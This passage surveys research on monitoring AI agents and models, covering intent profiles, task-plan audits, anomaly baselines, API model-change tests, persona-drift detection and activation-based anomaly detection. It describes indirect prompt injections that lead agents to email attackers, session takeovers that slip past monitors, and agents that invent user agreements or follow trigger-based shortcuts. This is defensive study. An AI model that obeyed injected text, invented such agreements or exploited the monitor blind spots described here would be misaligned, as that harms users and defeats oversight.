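The overall frequency of an action a is an average over tasks, p(a) = Σ p(g) p(a | g). This average is close to the action's frequency within each task g when the tasks are similar, but may not be close to its frequency in any task when they differ.

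Nobody can estimate the conditional probability by counting, since most requests to a general assistant are new. Advani uses a contrastive loss to learn a rough substitute from pairs of tasks and traces. Other researchers classify the action instead of estimating a probability. *ToolSafe* (2026), for instance, defines a function that takes the proposed action, the history, the user's request and the tool descriptions, and returns a safety label.

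The history includes everything the agent has read, so it can contain text written by an attacker. If a web page contains a hidden instruction to email a stranger, a vulnerable agent will probably send the email. Sending it then has a high probability given the full history, and the monitor would pass the action it should flag. The standard of comparison therefore has to come from sound runs or from material that an attacker cannot write to.

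### A written profile of the role

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes an agent's role with a five-part "intent profile". The right-hand column shows what the refund agent's profile might contain.

| Part | Contents | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Mission and criteria for success | Settle refund claims under the shop's policy |
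| Function | Permitted tasks and workflows | Look up, check, refund, reply |
| Tools | Permitted tools and conditions on their use | Refund no more than the order's price |
| Data | Permitted sources and restrictions | Only the orders of the customer in the session |
| Boundaries | Prohibited behaviour, when to refuse or escalate | Pass claims over $500 to a person |

A language model extracts the profile from company policy, a description of the agent's job, and the agent's configuration, which includes its instructions and tools. Where these conflict, company policy outranks the job description, which outranks the configuration. A lower source can fill a gap but cannot permit what a higher one forbids. The user's request is not a source, because the user may be mistaken or hostile. The model has to repeat the extraction only when the configuration or the policies change.

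A run conforms to the profile if every step is consistent with it in context, and violates it otherwise. An agent therefore conforms if it reads a hidden instruction and ignores it, but violates the profile if it uses a permitted tool for a purpose outside its job.

Copty and colleagues first tested whether the profile helps a language model sort requests into legitimate ones, innocent ones outside the agent's job, deliberate misuse and attacks. They used 887 synthetic samples for 35 agents. The average F1 over the four classes was 43% when the model read only the conversation, 45% when it also read the raw policies and configuration, and 79% when it read the profile instead. For innocent requests outside the agent's job, F1 rose from 8% with the raw policies and configuration to 76% with the profile.

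The profile is a digest of those same documents, so the gain comes from how it arranges them. *When Retrieval Metrics Mislead* (2026) similarly reports that structured decision states outperformed raw traces when the correct policy was supplied. Still, 34 points is a large gain for a rearrangement, and the benchmark may favour the profile, because a program generated the agents from a grid of purposes, workflows and capabilities and fixed the labels before a language model wrote any text. Real policy documents are unlikely to fit the profile's headings so neatly.

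The second test is closer to monitoring. It used 10,536 completed runs from AgentDojo, a public test suite in which agents handle office, travel, banking and Slack tasks while attackers try to hijack them through text in the tool results. This is called indirect prompt injection. Four monitors, all running on GPT-4o, had to pick out the 2,480 runs in which the attack succeeded.

| What the monitor used | AUROC | Precision at 0.5 | Recall at 0.5 |
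|---|---|---|---|
| Trace alone | 0.843 | 65.3% | 70.1% |
| Trace and raw configuration | 0.897 | 68.4% | 91.4% |
| AlignmentCheck | 0.909 | 95.9% | 91.2% |
| Trace and intent profile | 0.949 | 75.9% | 93.3% |

The profile beats both the bare trace and the raw configuration in every column. The comparison with AlignmentCheck, an open-source monitor that judges actions against the user's request, is less clear. The published figures imply that, at a threshold of 0.5, AlignmentCheck wrongly flagged about 1% of the other runs and the profile monitor about 9%. The two monitors' scores are not on a common scale, so a higher threshold could well reduce that 9%.

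AlignmentCheck normally answers only yes or no, but Copty and colleagues modified it to return a score. When that score is converted back to a yes or no at a threshold of 0.5, the recall and false-positive rate give an AUROC of about 0.95, the same as the role profile's. So I take the table as good evidence that a monitor needs some statement of what the agent is supposed to do, and weak evidence that a role profile works better than the user's own request.

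AgentDojo also barely tests the profile's distinctive use. Its users are trustworthy by design, so it has no cases like a customer trying to persuade a refund agent to do something outside its job. Only 97 of the runs were free of attacks, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary work is almost unmeasured.

### A permitted plan for each task

The intent profile describes the role, r. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) focuses on the task, g. "Least privilege" is the security principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires.

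Before the agent reads any tool output, a language model turns the user's request into a graph of permitted steps. Each node is a goal, listed with the tools the agent may use for it and any argument limits the request specifies, such as a named recipient. Arrows between nodes show which goal must come first. The model receives only the agent's instructions, the request and the full list of tools, so an instruction injected later in the session cannot expand the plan.

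Ordinary code then checks each call in about 6 microseconds. It blocks calls to tools that are outside the plan or out of order, and flags arguments outside the limits. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks who else is invited to a networking event and wants their email addresses. The plan permits calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contains an instruction to email an attacker. The agent tries to comply, but the audit blocks the email because the plan doesn't include sending one.

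Shavit replayed logged runs of an older GPT-4o agent on 76 held-out tasks. An attack counts as successful if it worked in the original run and the audit would not have flagged the first malicious call.

| Checks | Successful attacks | Normal tasks with a flag or block |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – |
| Permitted tools | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Permitted tools and arguments | 5.5% | 32.9% |
| Permitted tools, arguments and order | 3.3% | 40.4% |

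Most of the protection comes from the list of tools. Each further check adds a little security but many more false alarms. Some false alarms are unavoidable with this design because at least 15% of normal tasks needed a tool that was not in the plan.

Shavit recovered part of the loss by exempting calls that only read the user's own data, because an injected lookup does no damage until the agent writes or sends something. With that exemption and no check on order, the audit blocked 8.8% of normal tasks, and 4.3% of attacks reached their harmful step. AgentDojo's built-in filter, a much simpler defence in which a model picks the relevant tools before the agent starts, stopped nearly as many attacks (6.5% succeeded) and did not reduce the agent's success on normal tasks. A newer agent, GPT-5.2, also needed less protection, following the injected instruction in 0 of 20 runs in a small live trial.

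### Splice, drift and hijack

Shavit also built a conventional behaviour model of the person using the agent and tested it against the audit. It summarises the last 20 calls as a list of numbers, x, covering the share of each tool, the variety of its arguments and the timing between calls. The anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance,

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here μ is the usual value of each feature, Σ records how much the features vary and move together, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. A deviation counts more in a feature that rarely changes.

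One version learns μ and Σ from the current session as it goes along. The other learns them from 24 earlier sessions of the same user. Shavit simulated 12 users by stringing AgentDojo tasks together into sessions of about 51 calls, each user with a different mix of email, calendar and file work, and then created three kinds of trouble:

- **Splice:** partway through, another person takes over the session, so the tasks come from the user with the most different mix.
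- **Drift:** the tasks shift towards that other user's mix gradually.
- **Hijack:** one or two tasks contain an injection, and only the malicious calls count as positives.

Recall at a 5% false-positive rate, counted per call, was as follows.

| Detector | Splice | Drift | Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit against the task plan | 5.3% | 5.0% | 76.2% |
| Behaviour model, current session | 11.9% | 14.9% | 11.4% |
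| Behaviour model, user's earlier sessions | 24.2% | 12.8% | 7.2% |

Flagging calls at random would score 5%. The audit does no better on splice and drift, because the intruder's requests define new tasks and the agent carries them out faithfully. The behaviour models barely detect a hijack, because a few malicious calls hardly change the mix of the last 20 calls. At best, they miss three quarters of the calls after a takeover. A 5% false-alert rate per call also means two or three false alerts in an average normal session.

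The current-session version also gives no score until the 20th event. In sessions of about 51 calls, it could score 61% of events. In sessions of about 20 calls, it scored only 10%, and its AUROC fell to between 0.54 and 0.57. The refund agent's sessions of four to six calls would end before it gave any score. It also learns its baseline from the session itself, so if an intruder is there from the first call, the baseline will describe the intruder's behavior.

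Shavit tried combining the two by feeding the audit's score into the behaviour model as extra features. With the user's earlier sessions as the baseline, recall fell by 4.7 points on splice and 3.6 on drift. It rose by 4.9 on hijack, where the audit alone was already far better. For a takeover, the audit's score is just noise. Shavit suggests tying the plan to a user's standing role, so that a takeover would violate it, but has not tested this. The Microsoft profile is a standing role of this kind, but it is the agent's role rather than the user's, so a thief who asks a refund agent for refunds does not violate it.

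### A verifier trained on labelled anomalies

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead teach a model to recognise faults by training it on tens of thousands of faulty traces.

Such traces are scarce, so the team made them from expert traces in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web navigation and simulated physical tasks. They altered a single step in each, usually in the middle, and had a language model continue from there as if the step were normal. The alterations cover three kinds of fault: an error that makes the task fail, redundant steps such as a loop, and continuing when the task is impossible or already finished. Because the program chose which step to alter, it could label the location of every fault automatically. This produced 63,484 traces, half of them normal.

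They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to read a trace and return a verdict and the number of the first faulty step. The verifier would run every few steps so that the agent could go back to just before the fault and try again. Its F1, averaged over the normal and anomalous classes, was 81.8%, compared with 70.4% before fine-tuning. Its score for locating the fault improved more, from 5.5% to 53.8%.

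The training also carried over to a kind of task it had not included. When the team left the simulated physical tasks out of the training data, F1 on those tasks was 83.1%, compared with 83.8% when they were included. The location score fell more, from 52.5% to 38.3%. A baseline learned from one agent's tool calls could not transfer to a new domain in this way.

Unlike a baseline, TrajAD can also flag faults that the agent commits regularly. A verifier trained on loops will flag a loop no matter how often the agent gets into one. However, someone has to list the faults in advance, and TrajAD's list does not include attacks that look like competent work.

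The untrained models in the comparison had at most 8 billion parameters, so it doesn't show that training beats a strong judge. If the published precision (82.9%) and recall (82.5%) refer to the anomalous class, the verifier wrongly flagged about 17% of normal traces. At that rate, the refund shop would get roughly 1,700 false alerts a month.

### Habits, procedures and judges

Researchers disagree about which standard should come first. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026) argue in *Agent-Sentry* for learning from past runs, because companies deploy an agent for particular uses and its runs therefore repeat the same patterns of tools and data. They add that a person has to write and check a hand-written policy for each agent, and that a plan drawn up beforehand may not foresee what the task will require. Shavit's figure of 15% of tasks with a missing tool supports the last point. An executive at the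 security vendor Exabeam takes a similar view in a TechRadar opinion piece, *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, which calls for a separate baseline for every agent. The piece offers no measurements. It also recommends that monitoring consider whether the sequence of actions fits the agent's objective.

Agent-Sentry relies mainly on a classifier that tracks where the agent got each tool argument. A bank account number may come from the user's request, from a trusted source such as the contact list, or from an incoming email. An attacker can word the email in any way, but the number still comes from the email. On 3,299 normal traces and 2,081 traces of successful attacks from seven agents, the classifier decided 96.1% of actions on its own. The full system, which has two further layers, allowed 96.4% of normal traces and blocked 96.8% of attacks. It did worst on the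 GitHub and shopping agents, which often use values from untrusted text in their ordinary work.

These figures support the claim that single-purpose agents behave regularly. They are weaker evidence for a baseline monitor in the strict sense, because Sequeira and Iqbal trained the classifier on labelled attacks as well as normal runs.

The best evidence on written procedures comes from *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), which uses a test support desk much like the refund shop. The desk has seven tools and a written procedure: verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, refund the authorised amount and reply. A program generated 100 correct runs, then made 300 faulty ones by inserting one fault into each. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply stayed the same, for example when the agent paid the right amount without checking eligibility.

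A 14-billion-parameter judge flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 correct runs when it had the procedure, the full trace and an instruction to check each step. It had no examples of past behaviour. When the same model read only the request and the reply, it flagged the faulty runs exactly as often as the correct runs they came from, so it did not distinguish between them.

The judge's success was limited. Mohammadi also added one of four invented promises to some replies, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription. The judge caught one of the four every time, but the other three only once in 42 attempts. An 8-billion-parameter judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs. When a language model drove the agent instead of a script, a rerun of the 14-billion-parameter judge flagged only 6 of the 13 runs that a rule-based checker had marked as faulty. It also flagged 4 of the 47 runs that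 the checker had passed.

A rule that required the tools in the prescribed order made no errors on the scripted runs, but flagged 27 of those 47 runs. Some of these flags may be real lapses, because the checker doesn't detect when an agent skips the policy. Shavit likewise found that checking order gave the least protection relative to its drawbacks. TraceAegis, by Liu and colleagues, did well with learned sequences on a hospital agent that follows a fixed workflow. For an agent that improvises, the tools it uses and the origin of its data seem safer to learn than the order of its steps.

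One reason to combine the approaches is that fewer actions then need a judge. Sequeira and Iqbal send an action to their second layer, a list of argument values from earlier normal runs, only when the classifier is unsure. If the list doesn't settle it, the action goes to a judge, which had to decide 3.1% of actions. Suppose the user says "pay the bill from bills.txt" and the file contains a new account number. The number comes from an untrusted source and isn't on the list, so neither the classifier nor the list can decide. The judge can read the user's request and see that it calls for this payment, though a convincing fake invoice would still fool it.

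Shavit instead uses a judge to clear false alarms. A reasoning model reviewed only the calls that the audit had flagged, and it could not see tool outputs that might contain an attacker's text. With lookups exempt and order unchecked, the model cut the share of normal tasks with a flagged call from 27.6% to 21.1% and cleared none of the 226 harmful calls.

The methods also fail on different cases, as the splice and hijack results show. Since merging the scores made takeovers harder to detect, an operator would do better to let each method raise its own alerts. At the refund shop, it is easy to write a rule that requires the policy check before any refund, and a judge can compare the complaint with the order. Neither would stop thirty refunds of $45 to the same card, because each refund is correct for its own task. Only a baseline that covers many sessions, or a rule written by someone who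 had anticipated that fraud, would catch them.

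## Profiles of a model's outputs and internal activations

The refund shop rents the language model inside its agent, sending text to a provider's web address, called an endpoint, and getting text back. The provider can change the model behind the endpoint without telling anyone. It might install a new version, or quantize the old one, which means storing the model's weights less precisely so that it costs less to run. Faults can change a model's answers too. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, note that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks.

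A baseline of tool calls would show such a change only after the agent had handled many claims differently, and staff would still have to work out whether the model or the customers had changed. Staff could detect the change sooner by sending the model the same prompts every day and comparing its answers with stored ones. A company that runs its own model can also record the numbers the network computes while producing an answer, which may differ even when the answer doesn't.

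### Testing whether the answers have changed

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so one changed answer doesn't show that the model has changed. An operator has to compare samples of answers instead. While the model is working well, the operator sends it each of a fixed set of prompts many times and stores the answers as a reference. Later, the operator sends the same prompts again and uses a two-sample test to estimate how often an unchanged model would produce two samples that differ at least this much.

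Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, framed the problem this way and measured the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

P is the distribution of reference answers and Q the distribution of today's answers. E is an average over random draws of two reference answers, p and p′, and two of today's, q and q′. The kernel k measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are. So the first term is the average similarity within the reference answers, the second is the average similarity within today's answers, and the third is twice the average similarity between the two groups. If nothing has changed, answers are as similar across the groups as within them, and the terms cancel to zero.

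Suppose a prompt asks for a one-word ruling on a borderline claim. In the reference, the model answers "approve" 80% of the time and "refuse" 20%. Today it gives each answer half the time. Let k be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. Two reference answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two of today's answers match with probability 0.50, and a reference answer matches one of today's with probability 0.50. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18.

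Small samples can give an MMD above zero by chance, so the shop needs to know how large a value chance alone can produce. A permutation test pools all the answers, shuffles the labels "reference" and "today", and recalculates the MMD, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as large as the original, the result counts as a change. An unchanged model will still fail about one test in 20, so a shop that tests daily should expect around 18 false alarms a year.

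For longer answers, Gao and colleagues used a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. They sent 25 prompts an average of 10 times each and compared answers of up to 50 tokens. The test detected a median of 77.4% of cases in which they had quantized a model or added a watermark to its text, though it detected the mildest quantization far less often. It always detected a swap to another model, except within the Llama family, where it detected about three quarters of swaps for some pairs.

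In the summer of 2024, researchers tested whether 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models matched the weights Meta had released, and 11 failed. The same test can compare an endpoint with itself at an earlier date, which makes it a baseline monitor. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) treats configuration changes under an unchanged model name as a separate problem from substitution, since the provider may not consider them changes to the model.

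### Cheaper and more specific tests

The shop could test 250 long answers every week, but hourly checks would be expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gets more information from each request. Before a model picks a token, it computes a probability for every possible token, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The method sends the single letter "x" in ten requests and averages these values for the first token of the answer. The values vary slightly between identical requests, partly because other customers' requests share the same hardware, so the method still needs a permutation test.

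Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these values, so their 2026 paper uses only the answers. At the lowest randomness setting, most prompts produce the same first token every time. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that the model always returns the same token.

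The monitor finds several tied prompts in advance, where the model's top tokens are about equally likely, and samples each one 50 times for the reference. Each check then samples three answers to each of five prompts. If each prompt had two equally likely tokens, an unchanged model would give three identical answers to each of the five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks (0.25⁵). A search of 131 commercial endpoints found tied prompts for 73 to 78% of them, depending on how extensive the search was.

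*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares tool choices instead of text. It gives the model 20 tasks, each with several equally suitable tools, such as three calendar services, and records which tool the model picks. Models have stable preferences among equivalent tools, apparently acquired in training. The test uses the MMD with the simple matching kernel from the "approve" and "refuse" example.

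Two papers from October 2026 focus on limiting false accusations against providers. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask the model to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours and combine the results into a single p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) allow for the many legitimate ways providers can serve the same model.

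| What the test compares | Requests per check | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of long answers | 250 | Median of 77.4% of quantized or watermarked models detected | Gao and colleagues |
| Log probabilities of one token | 10 | AUROC 0.915 on small changes | Chauvin and colleagues (2025) |
| First token for tied prompts | 15 | AUROC 0.9 on small changes | Chauvin and colleagues (2026) |
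| Choice among equivalent tools | 1,000 | All 630 pairs of different models told apart | Wang and colleagues |
| Choices from short lists | 250 | "High" detection rates over 240 model swaps | Miao and colleagues |
| Likelihood of the answers | A few hundred | Detects substitution in 10% of requests | Mei and colleagues |

The results can't be ranked because the tests were evaluated on different changes, and an AUROC of 0.9 doesn't mean a detection rate of 90%. Still, the two papers by Chauvin and colleagues both ran Model Equality Testing on their own benchmark of small changes. It scored 0.670 in the first paper, and 0.61 in the second when limited to the budget of the tied-prompt method. At GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log probabilities and about $2.20 with tied prompts.

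The tied-prompt method also detected lasting changes in 8 of 53 commercial endpoints over 23 days. One provider's public log confirmed the clearest case, in which the provider had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The other seven may also be real, but nobody has confirmed them.

### Deciding which changes matter

Providers often add hidden instructions to a customer's prompt, which can change the wording of an answer even when the model is the same. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding three kinds of system message to five unchanged models. Model Equality Testing reported a change in 10 of the 15 cases, including three in which the message was a single space, while the tool-choice test reported a change in only one. Of nine third-party endpoints, the tool-choice test passed seven and Model Equality Testing passed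 one, but nobody outside the providers knows which verdicts were right.

A test unaffected by hidden instructions suits a customer who wants to know whether the provider has swapped the model. But the hidden instructions can also be the problem. In three incidents in 2025, someone deployed a modified system prompt for the version of Grok on X, and a tool-choice test might well have missed all three. The shop would do best to run a cheap, sensitive test often and, when it detects a change, use the tool-choice test to check whether the model's choices have changed too.

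A dishonest provider could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. The tool-choice test failed to detect GPT-4o-mini substituted for GPT-4o once half of the requests went to the real model. Mei and colleagues report much better sensitivity for their test, which also met its false-alarm target on all 26 plain, honest endpoints they checked.

A more basic limitation is that fixed prompts detect only changes that affect every user, so they miss an attack on a single session. If a customer's message hijacks the refund agent at noon, the test at one o'clock will run on an unchanged model.

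### Persona drift within a session

An agent's behaviour can get worse over a long session even when the model stays the same. A coding agent may forget an instruction to test its work, or claim that the user agreed to something an hour ago. In *Nautilus Compass*, Wang (2026) calls this persona drift and presents a monitor for it that needs no access to the model.

The monitor compares each user prompt with a set of short sentences called anchors. Positive anchors describe good working habits, such as checking that a website loads after an update. Negative anchors describe known mistakes, such as pasting a password into a file. A separate model turns the prompt and the anchors into embeddings. The drift score is the prompt's average similarity to its three closest positive anchors minus its average similarity to its three closest negative ones. Some anchors are weighted more heavily. A score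 below −0.032 raises an alert, as does a close match with any single negative anchor.

The wording of the anchors mattered most. General maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness" gave an AUROC of 0.51, which is chance. When Wang rewrote them as concrete first-person sentences, it rose to 0.79. It later reached 0.92, but only after Wang added anchors based on mistakes in the same 100 test prompts. The abstract gives 0.83 on separate prompts from real sessions, but this figure is hard to rely on because the section describing those prompts lists the results as still to come.

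Many of the false alerts came from reminders and tool notifications, which the software around a coding agent sends through the same channel as the user's messages. Their technical vocabulary often resembled a negative anchor. Wang informally estimates that a simple filter for these messages removed about 80% of false alerts in the author's own sessions. Any monitor that reads an agent's messages should probably identify who sent each one.

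Nautilus Compass scores the user's prompts, not the agent's actions. If a user writes "now update the payment page" and the agent doesn't test the change, the monitor misses the mistake because the prompt looks harmless. The anchors are mostly handwritten, although user feedback adjusts their weights. The monitor therefore works more like a list of known risky requests than a learned baseline of the agent's persona.

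Wang also measured whether showing the alert to the agent's model improved its answers. Across six models, the alert raised scores for refusing to invent past agreements by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three other behaviours didn't change significantly. With four independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of getting at least one significant result by luck is nearly one in five.

### Distances between activations

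Activations are the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. A language model produces thousands of them for each token at each layer. To build a baseline, an operator runs the model on normal inputs, records the activations and learns how they usually vary together.

The standard score is the Mahalanobis distance, which Shavit applied to the mix of an agent's tools. The formula is the same, but the features are now activations. Without the small constant λ, two activations x₁ and x₂ with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 have the squared distance

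D² = (x₁² − 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19

| Point | Calculation | D² |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 | about 4 |
| (2, −2) | (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 | 80 |

At both (2, 2) and (2, −2), each activation is two standard deviations from its average, so a separate band for each activation would treat the two points alike. But these activations usually rise and fall together. If they follow a joint normal distribution, about one ordinary observation in eight is more unusual than (2, 2), and practically none is more unusual than (2, −2).

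With thousands of activations, the covariance matrix Σ has millions of entries. If the operator has fewer examples than activations, Σ has no inverse. Common remedies are to add the constant λ, as Shavit did, or to keep only the few directions in which the data vary most.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Suppose the refund agent normally approves a claim because the photograph shows a broken kettle, but today it approves one because the customer's message contains a phrase that triggers approval. The kettle in today's photograph is also broken, so the decision is correct and differs from a normal approval only in its reason. The tool calls are normal and the reply is polite.

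The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems honest and controllable, proposed checking whether a model produced an output for the usual reasons. Paul Christiano set out the idea in 2022 under the name mechanistic anomaly detection. The detector learns a baseline of what happens inside the model on trusted inputs and flags inputs on which something different happens.

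Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested the idea at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to use a faulty shortcut when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. They then trained detectors only on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The detectors had to pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with names that were not in the detectors' training data.

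In an earlier version of the data, all normal prompts contained "Alice" and all abnormal ones "Bob", so a detector could succeed by recognising the name. Detection became harder on most tasks once the names varied.

The team tried several kinds of information about the model's internal state, including its activations and attributions, which are estimates of how much the answer would change if part of the network behaved differently. For each kind, they used scores such as the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which measures whether a point has fewer close neighbours than its neighbours have.

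The Mahalanobis distance on activations had an average AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. The best detectors trained only on trusted data reached 0.852 and 0.762. AUROC differed greatly between tasks, as the averages over detectors for four of the tasks show.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
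| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

On some tasks, Llama had hardly learned the faulty shortcut, so there was little to detect. But the detectors also failed on the population and sentiment tasks, where Llama had learned it. On the population task, the mix of true and false answers changed sharply between training and testing, which may have made the detectors less accurate.

Cases where the faulty shortcut gives the right answer bear directly on the Alignment Research Center's question, because the output is identical whether or not the model uses the shortcut. In these cases, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.828 for Mistral and 0.750 for Llama, slightly better than when the answers differed. A monitor that reads only the answers could not detect the shortcut here. However, the detector may be picking up the model's recognition of a Bob-like name rather than the shortcut. In a real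 deployment, an unusual reason for an output might not come with such a clear signal.

Combining detectors didn't help much. Across tasks and layers, the results of the two main activation-based scores correlated at 0.97, so they mostly succeeded and failed together. Attribution was more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply adding it to the activations didn't improve the results.

Access to unlabelled test data did help. A detector that looked for directions in which the new data varied more than the trusted data reached 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. But abnormal cases were common in this test. At the refund shop, where perhaps 1% of sessions are real problems, abnormal cases would add much less variation, and the advantage could disappear. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the methods may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but must improve before anyone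 relies on them where mistakes are serious. They tested small models on simple questions, which is very different from monitoring an agent that handles a hundred steps of code.

A newer method, from *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026), needs no stored baseline because it compares the activations for a model's response with those for its prompt. It counts the prompt tokens whose nearest neighbour is another prompt token. A high count means the response lies apart from the prompt, which may be a sign that the model made something up. The method was competitive with other two-sample tests at detecting such errors. It might reveal a reply from the shop's agent that isn't based on the order record, but it wouldn't show whether the agent is behaving differently from last month.

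### Baselines and probes

Researchers also read activations with probes, which are small classifiers trained on labelled examples of the behaviour they should detect, such as true and false statements. A baseline learns only from normal examples. The persona vectors that Wang discusses belong with probes, because researchers find the direction for a trait such as flattery by contrasting prompts that bring it out with prompts that don't.

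A probe identifies what it has detected, and with good labels it is usually the better detector of that one thing. It is weaker on behaviour that the labels don't cover. Johnston and colleagues trained a probe to separate common misconceptions from correct statements, hoping it would also respond to the faulty shortcuts. On Mistral it averaged 0.642, well below plain Mahalanobis distance, which averaged 0.816. Similar probes worked much better in earlier research on models trained to misbehave when they encounter a trigger.

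As with classifiers for tool calls, an operator who has examples of a known fault should train a probe on them and keep the baseline for everything else. For both, the operator has to choose the score that triggers an alarm and recheck the monitor after each model update, because the new network may represent the same inputs differently.

### Who has access

Anyone who can send prompts to a model, including customers, journalists and regulators, can test its outputs. *You've Changed* (2025) suggests that developers could share the collected answers through community-run observatories, so that they don't each have to pay for the same tests. Tests that use log probabilities are possible only if the provider returns them.

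Activations are available to the provider and to organisations that run a model on their own machines. For example, a doctoral project at the University of Edinburgh plans to learn the normal activations of image-recognition networks in STMicroelectronics' chip factories, where checking every answer isn't practical. The refund shop could do the same if it switched to an open-weight model and hosted it. If it keeps renting, it has to rely on the provider to monitor activations and pass on alerts, while testing the outputs itself to check on the provider.

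## Turning scores into alerts, and why most alerts can be false

An anomaly score is of little use to staff until they know how often ordinary sessions score as high. In the earlier examples, a session that paid a refund before the policy check had a mean surprise of 3.64, and an odd pair of activations had a squared distance of 80. These numbers are on different scales, and the shop needs a threshold for each to decide when to alert staff. It can set a threshold without any examples of faults, but that threshold only controls how often the monitor raises a false alarm.

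### Setting a threshold from normal sessions

The shop first sets aside some normal sessions that the monitor did not learn from. These form the calibration set, and the monitor scores each of them once. When a new session arrives, the monitor counts how many of the n calibration scores are at least as high as the new one and calculates the conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

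Suppose the calibration set contains 999 sessions and four of them score at least as high as the session with the $900 refund. Then p = 5/1,000 = 0.005. If the shop wants a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor raises an alert whenever p is at most 0.01, so it raises one for this session.

The two 1s in the formula count the new session itself. If it is an ordinary session that arose in the same way as the other 999, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so its chance of being in the top ten is 1%. This calculation assumes that new normal sessions resemble the calibration sessions. The exact condition, called exchangeability, is that shuffling the old and new sessions would not change any of the probabilities.

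The guarantee holds for almost any scoring method, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out, so the shop can use it with transition surprise, an isolation forest or an autoencoder. But the guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that scored sessions at random would also flag 1% of normal sessions, while catching only 1% of faulty ones.

A fixed threshold gives the same result as calculating p each time. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026) presents a detector for groups of agents that jointly scout a network while each one looks harmless. It sets its threshold from 299 harmless streams of web traffic. For a target of 1%, the threshold is the third-highest of their scores. A new stream that scores higher has at most two of the 299 above it, so its p-value is at most 3/300, or 1%.

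With n calibration sessions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). A false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore needs at least 9,999 calibration sessions, which is about a month of the refund shop's traffic. With fewer, no session can get a p-value low enough to trigger an alert, however strange it is.

Even with 9,999 sessions, the false-positive rate is 1 in 10,000 only on average over all the calibration sets the shop might have collected. The threshold is then the highest calibration score, so it will be too low if the month happened to contain none of the odder kinds of normal session. The chance that the true false-positive rate is above 1 in 10,000 is 0.9999^9,999, or about 37%.

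A shop that wants more certainty needs more data. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum number of independent normal cases for a 95% chance of staying within a false-positive rate α. The number n has to be large enough that

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The left-hand side is the chance that none of the n cases falls among the highest-scoring fraction α of all normal cases. The formula gives an n of 59 for a rate of 5% and 29,956 for a rate of 1 in 10,000.

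The monitor compares every later session with the same calibration scores, so an unlucky calibration set affects them all. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that this makes the p-values of different sessions dependent, which matters to an operator who tests thousands of deployments at once.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) offer a likely example in *PrefixGuard*. They trained monitors to warn that an agent's run would fail, with a false-alarm budget of 10%. On one customer-service benchmark, they trained 18 versions and calibrated them on the same 718 successful runs. All 18 exceeded the budget on the test runs, with average false-alarm rates between 10.8% and 13.1%.

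### Poor calibration data

The calibration sessions have to be separate from the training sessions. A model usually fits its training sessions more closely than new ones, so the training sessions get lower scores, and a threshold based on those scores flags too many new sessions. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) describes the standard split into training and calibration parts. The split also saves work, because the monitor can compute all the calibration scores in advance.

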